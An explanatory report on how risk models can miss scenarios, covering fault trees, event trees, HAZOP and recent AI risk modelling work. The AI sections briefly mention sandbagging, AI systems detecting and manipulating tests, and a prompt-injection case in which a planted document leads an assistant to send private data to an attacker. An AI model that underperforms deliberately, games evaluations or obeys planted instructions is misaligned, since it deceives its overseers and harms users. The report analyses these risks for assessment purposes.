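# Methods for checking the structure and completeness of risk models, and their use on AI risk models

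## What can be wrong with a risk model besides its numbers?

A risk model describes how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Engineers have built such models for nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and for chemical plants, spacecraft and offshore oil wells. Regulators use them to help decide whether a design is safe enough. Researchers have begun to build them for artificial intelligence, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) judged the public examples not yet comprehensive.

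A risk model can go wrong in its parameters or in its structure. The parameters are the quantities that analysts assign numbers to, such as how often a pipe breaks. The structure is the choice of scenarios, boundary, events and links between events. A scenario is one sequence of events leading from a starting event to harm, and the scenario set is all the scenarios in the model. Most mathematical techniques in risk analysis deal with parameters. The methods for checking structure are more varied. Teams work through a design with a list of prompts, outsiders review a finished model, rival groups model the same system and compare results, and analysts grade the evidence behind each assumption or try to estimate how many scenarios are missing.

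### Risk as a set of triplets

The most widely used definition of risk comes from two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario gives one line of a table, a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, in which sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage. The risk is the whole table:

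R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The scenario list is therefore part of the risk. Two analysts with different lists have described different risks, even if they agree on every number that their lists share. A list of hazards is not enough to describe a risk, because a hazard is only a condition or capability that can lead to harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

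They also objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Expected damage is the mean of that curve. It simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out most of the information in the curve.

### Event trees and fault trees

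An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, which upsets the system and calls for a response. It branches at each pivotal event, such as a safeguard working or failing, until every path reaches an end state such as "no damage" or "oil spill". BSEE (2017), the US regulator of offshore drilling, builds its scenarios this way. A 2002 NASA guide calculates the frequency of a path by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the conditional probability of each branch along the path. As an invented example, suppose a well kick, a surge of fluid from the rock into an oil well, happens once in ten years. The blowout preventer fails to seal the well in one kick out of a hundred, and the emergency response fails in one of ten such cases. The path to a spill then has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.0001 a year.

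To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with one undesired event, such as "blowout preventer fails to seal", and works backwards through its causes to basic faults such as a broken valve or an operator's mistake. The levels are joined by gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the faults below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate requires all of them. Fault trees often supply the probabilities for the branches of an event tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) warns that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those that the analyst finds most credible. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) kept the warning when they updated the text for NASA as *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*.

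A wrong link between events can distort the result as badly as a missing event. One example in the *Fault Tree Handbook* has two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. If the amplifiers fail independently and the system fails only when both do, an AND gate gives a system failure probability of one in a million. But a short circuit in either amplifier brings the system down. Short circuits make up 5% of amplifier failures, and the example cautiously assumes that another 5%, from miscellaneous faults, have the same effect. Including these failures raises the system's failure probability to two in ten thousand, which is 200 times higher, even though each amplifier's failure probability is unchanged.

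### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Writing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, sorted the gaps in an analyst's knowledge into three kinds. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the engineers' name for modelling of this sort.)

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, such as the rate at which a pump fails to start. Analysts express it as a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation, using fairly mature methods.

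Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to represent something. They may differ over how the seals of a reactor's coolant pump behave once cooling stops, or over whether a safety system needs one working pump or two. The second disagreement changes the logic of the tree. Analysts usually choose one approach and then check how much the result changes under another.

Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) classes it as a special form of model uncertainty. "Structural uncertainty" is a convenient name for model and completeness uncertainty together. It means doubt about whether the model has the right form, whatever its parameter values.

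Incompleteness is the hardest of these problems to see, because a reader can question a doubtful parameter or assumption that appears in the model, but an omission may leave no trace. BSEE calls completeness "perhaps the single most critical issue" in risk modelling. Some omissions are known. Drouin and colleagues mention fires started by earthquakes, which analysts may skip for lack of resources, and the effects of ageing and organisational weakness, for which no agreed method exists. For a known omission, the analyst can attempt a bounding analysis, which puts a deliberately pessimistic figure on the missing item and checks whether it matters. This can't be done for a scenario that nobody has thought of, so Drouin and colleagues turn to protections outside the model, such as safety margins.

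### A missing scenario in figures

Suppose a company models three kinds of accident and misses a fourth.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Damage | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | $50 million | $10 million |
| B | 0.05 | $200 million | $10 million |
| C | 0.01 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Modelled total | | | $30 million |
| D (omitted) | 0.02 | $5 billion | $100 million |
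| True total | | | $130 million |

The company's analyst allows for every frequency being wrong by a factor of two. Halving them all gives $15 million a year and doubling them gives $60 million, so the analyst reports that range, but the true figure is more than $120 million.

Better expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts, would not correct the company's figure. Perfect experts would confirm that the three frequencies are exactly 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. The range would shrink to $30 million, and the company would be more confident in the wrong figure. The experts could help if asked what else might happen, but searching for scenarios needs its own procedure.

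Parameter sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see which of them change the result, fails for a related reason. Leaving scenario D out is arithmetically the same as setting its frequency to zero with certainty, so doubling the inputs still leaves D's contribution at zero. The analysis would also misdirect the company's spending by showing A, B and C as equally important, at a third of the risk each, when D accounts for 77% of the true total.

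It would take a very long time to detect the mistake from accident records, because the model implies 0.26 accidents a year and the true figure is 0.28. The chance of a whole decade passing without scenario D is about 82%. Overestimating the frequency of one accident may offset underestimating another, but omitting an accident can only lower the model's estimate of the total damage.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so careful analysis of the listed scenarios should reassure no one. One of Kaplan and Garrick's two replies was that the same limitation applies to whatever people would build in place of reactors, so it cannot count against reactors alone. That holds only if the scenario lists for the alternatives are incomplete to a similar degree, and accidents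 have revealed many more of the scenarios for a technology with a long history of them than for a new one.

Their other reply was to add a line N+1 to the table, an "other" category for everything not yet thought of, and to estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. TU Delft's course text *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this method. It forces the analyst to state a frequency that would otherwise be implicitly zero. But the company above could learn little about the frequency of D from ten years without such an event, and nothing about its damage.

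### The choices open to an analyst

Scenario D could be missing because nobody imagined it. Any of six ordinary decisions about the model's structure could also have removed it or reduced it to almost nothing.

| Choice | How it could hide scenario D |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The accident starts at a supplier, and the model covers only the company's own site. |
| Type of loss | The damage falls on neighbours, and the model counts only the company's property. |
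| Time horizon | The danger comes with ageing equipment, after the ten years that the model covers. |
| Level of detail | The model has a single entry for "fire", with the damage of a typical fire. |
| Dependence between events | Two safeguards share a power supply, and the model treats their failures as independent. |
| Which scenarios to drop | The analyst screens D out as too unlikely to matter. |

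A risk model can include a scenario and still get its frequency wrong if it treats dependent safeguard failures as independent. Suppose the starting event for scenario D happens twice a year and each of two safeguards fails once in a hundred times. If the failures are independent, D happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0002, times a year and adds $1 million to expected damage. If both safeguards always fail together, D happens 0.02 times a year and adds $100 million.

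The choice of what to include within a model's boundary can also make its result misleading. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives an example in which the events inside the boundary have probabilities of around one in a thousand, and the analyst ignores events outside it with probabilities of around one in ten thousand. Duplicating the equipment inside the boundary lowers the calculated probability of failure to one in a million. The ignored events now dominate, and the system is a hundred times less safe than the calculation suggests. The handbook interprets a result such as 10⁻¹⁶ to mean that the system will fail "in a way not considered". The omitted cause can be as ordinary as routine maintenance. In another of the handbook's examples, hardware faults make a system unavailable with a probability of one in a million, while a scheduled maintenance check of five minutes a month makes it unavailable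 about one ten-thousandth of the time.

None of these choices is improper in itself. Every model needs a boundary, and the handbook itself advises analysts short of money, time or staff to draw it closer in and expect less from the results. But an analyst with a stake in the answer, whether working for a company that wants a licence or a campaigner who wants the regulator to refuse it, can use these choices to get a preferred result without falsifying a number. The analyst can keep looking for scenarios while the total is unwelcome and stop when it becomes acceptable, or accept a convenient argument for independence and look no further. Each decision will have a respectable, documented reason, and an auditor who checks the inputs will find no errors in them.

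There is better evidence that this latitude exists than that people exploit it. Lauridsen and colleagues compared seven teams' analyses of one ammonia store. They list the choice of boundaries, the analyst's background and the regulatory setting among the sources of variation, even though this was a research exercise with no licence at stake. They also cite an earlier exercise in which the error ranges reported by individual teams were clearly narrower than the spread between teams. There is at least one example of the effect of an unwelcome answer. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that, early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

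### Three tests for a method

Any method that promises to catch structural faults has to pass three tests.

Good evidence that a method finds real omissions would be scenarios it identified that later happened, planted faults it found in an experiment, or a comparison with other methods on the same system. The length of the list it produces is poor evidence, since a long list can still omit a real scenario. The *Fault Tree Handbook* also warns about analysts who fill in the forms and mistake that for analysis.

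An analyst who wants a particular result may be able to steer a risk model towards it. How easily they can do so depends largely on who draws the model's boundary, who picks the participants and who decides when the search for scenarios is over. It also matters whether outsiders can see a record of the scenarios the team considered and rejected, since that is one of the few places where steering would be visible.

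Many of the established methods may not fit AI, because they start from a drawing of the system and a list of parts whose functions the designers know. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers of current AI models have no complete blueprint of the internal logic, because training produces it. Some of the harms also depend on criminals or terrorists, who choose their own ways to cause harm and don't appear in any engineering drawing.

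## How are AI risk models built, and where can they leave something out?

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic procedures for quantifying AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. AI developers mostly base their safety rules on what a system can do. The SaferAI researchers wanted to estimate the resulting harm, in units a regulator could compare with a limit.

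### From test scores to damage

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do, mainly scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how much an AI system with a given score would change each quantity. The change is the uplift.
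6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a distribution of annual damage.

For deliberate misuse, the risk equation multiplies four quantities:

annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success by 10%, the total almost triples to about $59 million. The probability of success is usually also a product, with one probability for each step the attacker has to complete, as on a path through an event tree.

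The numbers in the cyber study are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions yet. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other risk models, the estimates came from language models instructed to answer as various kinds of cybersecurity expert. Both groups estimated the ransomware model, and the human experts' estimates of the rise in risk were much larger, in places more than ten times larger. But most of a risk model's structure is fixed in steps 1 and 2, before these numbers are estimated.

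### From 560 combinations to nine risk models

The search for scenarios starts from a grid of actors, targets and attack types. The actors range from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states), on a scale devised at the US research institute RAND. The targets come from US and British lists of critical infrastructure, and the attack types come from a study of real incidents. Murray and colleagues report 560 combinations, which matches five actor levels multiplied by the 16 sectors on the US list and seven attack types. Modelling them all would be impractical because one risk model can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work.

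The method paper gives several rules for cutting the list. Modellers favour combinations that have been common in the past, because these represent what attackers really do, and add a few new elements for variety. They remove unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then look for scenarios in which AI makes attacks better, more numerous or possible for the first time. The cyber study uses slightly different rules. It selects scenarios by historical prevalence, realism and expected uplift, removes near-duplicates, and no longer has a separate rule for novelty.

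After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, the modellers settled on nine scenarios.

| Actor | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business email | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Organisations with money or valuable data |
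| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial controls | Small infrastructure sites |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial controls | Large infrastructure sites |
| OC5 | Espionage | Targets of interest to states |

The two pairs that differ only in target size are meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims.

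The modellers sorted the infrastructure sectors into four groups, but no risk model covers the group made up of transport and emergency services. The published groups also omit dams, food and agriculture, and nuclear facilities, which are on the US list. Murray and colleagues say that they often had to narrow a scenario so that they could estimate it, and that covering much more of the total cyber risk would take many more models. The nine results therefore do not add up to the total, and nobody has estimated what share of it they represent.

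The grid leaves out some scenarios. Its scale of actors has no entry for an AI agent working on its own, and its attack types come from past incidents. Experts told the SaferAI team that AI might lead to new actors attacking new targets by new means, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-driven worms. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards historically common scenarios, but argue that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is a reasonable guess about how often novel scenarios will occur, but a rare scenario can still account for most of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risk where extreme losses matter most.

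The realism rule has a more specific weakness. The cyber study gives the example that hobbyists generally cannot attack critical infrastructure. That may be true without AI, but whether it stays true with AI is one of the things an uplift model should help determine. Measuring uplift as a multiple of the baseline doesn't solve this, because if no hobbyist has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero and so is any multiple of it. Murray and colleagues discuss this case and conclude that it is a different modelling problem. They say their approach would not work for wholly new kinds of attack, which they call unknown unknowns.

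Under the expected-uplift rule, modellers must predict the model's main output before they build the model. In two of the nine scenarios that passed the rule, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of the time. The authors suspect that this happened partly because the language models gave overly narrow ranges, so it doesn't prove the original expectation wrong. A developer that wanted a low total could still use the rule to discard an awkward scenario by declaring that AI would make no difference to it.

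### How a chosen scenario can lose pathways

The cyber team broke scenarios into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between computers on a network. They left out a tactic if failing at it would not stop the attack, or if another step already accounted for its success. Each risk model has one main path, and the attacker must succeed at every step on it.

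Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, because such dependencies quickly make a model too complicated. As a result, the model can miss some harm. For example, many ransomware gangs both steal a victim's files and encrypt them. A gang that steals the files but fails to encrypt them can still demand money to keep them private, but a model that requires both steps would record a failure with no damage. According to the cyber study, the Clop gang, once known for doing both, now increasingly just steals data.

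As a further simplification, the SaferAI team does not model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although attacks that are more likely to succeed should attract more attackers. The experts estimate both terms of the risk equation with AI in mind, so the average effect may be roughly right. But the model would underestimate how often both are high in the same year.

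Choosing the level of detail is harder. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, show where AI helps most and match the narrow skills that benchmarks test. But Murray and colleagues argue that dividing a model into smaller steps can leave out pathways. An expert who estimates the chance that a state gains access to a network can draw on everything they know about how states do it. If the question is split, the modeller has to name particular routes and will miss some real ones. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for each small step, so their combined answers would not describe a coherent attack.

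Suppose an expert puts the chance that an attacker gains initial access at 40%. The modeller replaces that estimate with two independent routes, phishing at 20% and a software flaw at 15%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32%. The other eight percentage points came from routes that the expert had in mind but the new model omits, such as a bribed employee or a compromised supplier. The SaferAI researchers try to limit this loss by leaving a step whole when splitting it would introduce more error than it removes. For the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown, they prefer to model initial access as a single step.

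The SaferAI models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events and the probabilities that connect them. Modellers normally correct for missing routes by adding a "leak" term, which is the probability that an event happens by a route outside the diagram. In the example above, a leak of about 12% would restore the expert's original figure. The leak accounts for missing routes to a single event, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category accounts for scenarios missing from a whole table. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, although they acknowledge its importance and do not claim to have included every route. Changing it would take little work, and even a rough figure would show how much the result depends on the list of routes being complete.

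All nine risk models leave out the possibility that the benchmark scores understate what an AI system can do. Testers may fail to draw out all of the system's capabilities, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make every estimate based on that system's scores too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if modellers included this possibility, it would influence the results more than any other parameter.

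### Harms and defences outside the boundary

The SaferAI team intends its method for four kinds of risk, which they see as sharing an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They do not claim that it works for bias, or for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. This limit is sensible and openly stated, and it is a problem only if someone reads the result as the risk from AI as a whole.

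The cyber models also count only economic damage, so that every scenario is measured in the same unit. An attack on infrastructure can kill people, but the total would include those deaths only to the extent that someone assigned them a monetary value.

Two other omissions push the estimates up. The models leave out new measures that defenders might take in response to AI, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, because this was still possible with even the leading systems at the time of writing. An overestimate from either omission could offset an underestimate elsewhere and hide it in the total.

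### A wider search with less detail

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) chose breadth over depth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors using their method go through a taxonomy with four headings: what the AI system can do, what it knows, what access and tools it has, and which parts of society or nature it could harm.

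For each entry, the assessor imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else fixed and asks what harm becomes possible. This includes harm from the system's mistakes and harm from the system doing something too well. Deeper versions of the procedure also examine pairs of entries. For example, expertise in computer security may be harmless in a system without network access but dangerous in one that has it.

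The assessor then traces causes in both directions. They might work forwards from an assistant that can add outside documents to its own reference files. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. Weeks later, the assistant retrieves the instructions while answering a routine question and sends private data to the attacker. The assessor would also work backwards from the leak, looking for everything that could cause it. If this backward search finds a cause that the forward search missed, the forward search was incomplete.

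Wisakanto and colleagues also list ways that harm can spread, which covers some of the diffuse harms that SaferAI leaves out. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. Each error is small, but the errors accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar systems with the same bias, and medical practice adapts to relying on them. This harm involves no attacker and no single moment when an attack succeeds.

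Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but say it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Assessors have to cut the list here too, using an early impression of severity that draws partly on well-known threats. The organisation chooses how deep the assessment will go before it starts, and the assessors decide when they have looked at enough scenarios under each heading. They must write down their reasons, which a reviewer can then challenge. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may focus too much on the categories and examples provided, and that bad incentives could seriously degrade the results.

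There is little evidence so far that the wider search finds more of the scenarios that matter. Outside experts praised the decomposition of scenarios and the tracing in both directions, but the workbook was still in early user testing, and studies of its coverage were left for later. Its headline figure is the highest risk level among the scenarios, not the sum of their risks, so many moderate risks could add up to something serious without changing it.

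### How one developer chooses its threats

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is organised around threats the company has already selected. One threshold is for AI systems that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Other thresholds concern help with new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and Anthropic handles other risks elsewhere.

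Anthropic's research threshold shows how convenience can narrow the search for risks. The threshold covers any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic's evaluations cover only AI research. Anthropic gives three reasons: AI research probably suits current systems best, it is easier to assess than the other fields, and faster progress there could bring on all the other threats. The second reason concerns ease of measurement, and a dangerous advance could come first in another field.

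Since February 2026 the policy has also required Risk Reports, which explain how a system's capabilities, the specific threats and the safeguards fit together. These reports are closer to a risk model than a list of capability thresholds is, and the company aims to have outsiders review them. GovAI's commentary on the February version, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

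### Why a chemical plant is easier to check

A team reviewing a chemical plant can compare each part with what its designers meant it to do. If a pipe should carry a certain flow in one direction, then no flow, too much flow and reverse flow are recognisable faults. Even a large power network divides into generators, lines and transformers with known connections and failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not divide this way, despite researchers' efforts to interpret its inner workings. A general-purpose system also has no short list of intended uses, so it is often unclear what counts as a deviation.

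Attackers also adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which the first 100 failures inform the next attempt. If each attempt had a fixed 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. If the attacker learned enough to raise the chance steadily from 1% to 3%, it would be 87%. Chemical plants face saboteurs too, but most of their accidents start with things like corrosion, which does not adapt to inspections. Anthropic cautions that AI systems may themselves become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, in which case the system being assessed would shape some of the evidence in the risk model.

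The system under review also changes faster than most industrial plants do. On Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the cyber study, the best-known systems went from solving 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024 to about 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. New tools or further training can change what an existing system does. A scenario the modellers dropped as unrealistic may become realistic within a year, so someone has to review the rejected scenarios as well as update the numbers.

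Finally, reports of harm involving AI are still too scarce for much statistical analysis, and records of ordinary cyberattacks are incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The SaferAI team tested whether an expert reviewer would notice three falsified estimates, but that test did not cover missing scenarios. Murray and colleagues have also made a testable prediction. One of their ransomware models implies that attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, the other benchmark, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to see. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise was due to AI, because the AI systems and the attacks are changing at the same time.

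## How does HAZOP search for missing scenarios?

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is the chemical industry's standard way of finding out how a plant could go wrong. A team goes through the design section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For each combination, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next.

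### From factory work to chemical plants

In the 1960s Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, was building much larger plants than before, and some of them worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up (Crawley 2018, *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*). ICI already reviewed its designs, but it concluded that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who took part, according to safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (ASEMS, *HAZOP*).

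ICI gave the problem to its specialists in method study, who improved factory work by questioning each step of a job. The company used their approach on the design of a phenol plant in 1964 and tried the full procedure on a boiler plant in 1968. HAZOP spread through the chemical industry after the 1974 disaster at Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide to the method in 1977.

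### The procedure

The state government of New South Wales, Australia, can make a HAZOP a condition of planning consent. Its Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, including the plant's designers, its future operations manager and an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. The team works from a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments.

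1. Divide the design into nodes. A node is usually a length of pipe or a vessel.
2. State the node's design intent, which is what it should do and under what conditions.
3. Combine a guide word with a parameter, such as "no" with "flow", to get a deviation from that intent.
4. List the possible causes of the deviation and their consequences.
5. List the safeguards already in the design.
6. If the safeguards are not good enough, record an action and who will carry it out.
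7. Repeat for every deviation, and then for every node.

There are seven basic guide words. The examples here are for a pipe that carries blended fuel into a tank.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen at all | No fuel flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | The pressure in the pipe is too high |
| Less | A quantity is too low | The fuel flows too slowly |
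| As well as | The intended thing happens, and so does something else | Water arrives with the fuel |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens | One ingredient of the blend is missing |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Fuel flows back out of the tank |
| Other than | Something completely different happens | The pipe delivers a different liquid |

When the team has applied all the guide words to a pipe, it highlights that pipe on the drawing so everyone can see what is left. The team's job is to find problems, not to solve them during the session. The work is tedious, and the NSW Department of Planning advises keeping sessions to half a day.

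### One node of a distillation unit

The *HAZOP Guidelines* include a worked example for an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. In one node, a pump circulates oil through a gas-fired furnace to a heat exchanger, where the hot oil boils the kerosene. A controller opens or closes the furnace's gas valve to keep the distillation column at a set temperature. The team recorded four deviations for this node, shortened here.

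| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow | The pump fails | The column loses heat, so the controller opens the gas valve further and the furnace gets too hot | Add a flow sensor that shuts off the gas |
| High pressure | The oil expands as it heats up | A pipe bursts | Add a surge tank to hold the extra volume |
| High temperature | The gas valve sticks open, the controller fails or the heat exchanger is partly blocked | The furnace gets too hot | Add a temperature sensor that shuts off the gas |
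| Contamination | Moist air enters through a vent | Water in the oil turns to steam and explodes | Keep the air out with nitrogen |

In the first row, the controller does what its designers intended, and this makes the accident worse. The last row follows from the second. The original design had no surge tank, but the team proposed one to deal with high pressure, realised that it would need a vent, and then found that the vent could let in water.

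### Full coverage of deviations, partial coverage of causes

The grid of guide words and parameters makes it hard to overlook a deviation. If the team follows the procedure, somebody will ask about reverse flow in every pipe. But the grid does not supply the causes of a deviation. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators in the early 1990s. They judged HAZOP highly complete in the deviations it considers, but warned that a team can consider the right deviation and still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence. They also found some guide words hard to apply thoroughly because they are meant to catch everything.

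The procedure gives the team more than one chance to find a scenario. A failed pump may come up under "no flow" in one node and "high temperature" in the next. Crawley compares this to two independent trials, in which a double failure is unlikely but does happen. If a team misses a scenario one time in five at each opportunity, it will miss it both times only once in 25. This assumes the misses are independent, which they won't be if nobody in the room knows how the fault works.

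Crawley describes a valve on the drain of a refrigeration system. The valve was supposed to let oil out without letting air in, but its spring was stronger than the pressure in the system, so no oil could drain. The symbol on the drawing did not show the type of valve, so a team could have asked about "no flow" there and still had no reason to suspect the spring.

Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarises a 2015 critique of HAZOP by Paul Baybutt, a process safety specialist. The weaknesses include a lack of guidance on how to identify causes, difficulty in choosing parameters and poor handling of several deviations at once. The study also starts with a deviation, so the team has to reason backwards to the cause and forwards to the harm, which many people find unnatural. Baybutt's most serious point is that the method's apparent structure gives a "deceptive sense of security".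 The critique is an expert's list of problems and does not measure how often any of them leads to a missed scenario.

In at least one case, HAZOP found a scenario that later happened elsewhere. In 1984, a team studying drilling on the Clyde oil platform saw that a rush of gas could blow out the liquid seal in the separator that removes gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. During the 2010 disaster on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which had an off-the-shelf separator, gas blew out the seal and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley believes the Clyde team's findings could have reduced the damage.

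### How much do HAZOP teams miss?

MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares HAZOP with a "cold eyes" what-if review at three oil and gas facilities, extending the comparison in *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012). Before a what-if review meeting, an engineer follows the flow through the plant and lists what would happen if each component failed or an operator made a mistake. Each facility had already had a real HAZOP with an experienced leader, and MacGregor did not open the HAZOP worksheets until after the what-if reviews. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes of possible accidents, and the what-if reviews listed 1,682.

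The comparison has problems. MacGregor promotes the rival method, and nobody independently judged which of the causes were real. At two of the facilities, the what-if list came from preparation alone, without a full team review. At the third, a complex refinery unit, a different team did the what-if review later and with better drawings. Even there, the HAZOP team found 95 causes that the what-if review missed, while the what-if review found 1,024 that the HAZOP team missed. MacGregor also estimates that one facilitator's reviews could leave about 32 serious hazards unidentified in a year, but that figure depends on two guesses of 10% each.

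The kinds of omission are more informative than the totals. Two of the HAZOPs did not consider fire at all. Teams also mistakenly treated dependent failures as independent. They considered pumps and valves failing one at a time and assumed that this covered a power cut, which can stop several pumps at once. However, the HAZOP team at the simplest facility found five causes that nobody could have found from the drawings, because they involved things only people who worked at the site would know, such as maintenance and where the equipment stood.

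In a more recent experiment, Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues gave eight teams in Indonesia the same drawing of a vessel that separates gas, oil and water (*Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator for HAZOP Study*, 2026). Three experts used an industry checklist to agree on 54 scenarios that the teams should find. The teams found between 24% and 35% of them, 29% on average. The paper cites a 1982 study of a distillation unit in which HAZOP found only 22%.

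All eight teams considered a blocked outlet. But no team recorded anything for eight of the 18 types of deviation on the experts' list, including corrosion and the expansion of trapped liquid as it warms. A ninth team with the same training and habits would probably have missed them too. The experts' list may itself be incomplete. A team also got credit only if its worksheet stated both the cause and the consequence, so a scenario that a team discussed and dismissed without writing down counted as missed.

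Teams with more experienced leaders generally did better, and the leaders' experience accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between teams. Eight teams are too few to make that fraction reliable, but the pattern suggests that HAZOP never fully solved ICI's original problem, that reviews depended on who took part.

Another Indonesian study, *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (Mukharror et al., 2025), used a more reliable reference, checking 16 HAZOPs of similar facilities against the plants' own drawings. The researchers counted how many of the alarms, automatic shutdowns, relief valves and other safeguards on the drawings also appeared in the HAZOP worksheets. The share ranged from 12% to 83%. A missing safeguard can point to a missing scenario. Designers install a relief valve because they expect that pressure could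 get too high, so if the valve appears nowhere in the worksheet, the team may have overlooked the overpressure scenario.

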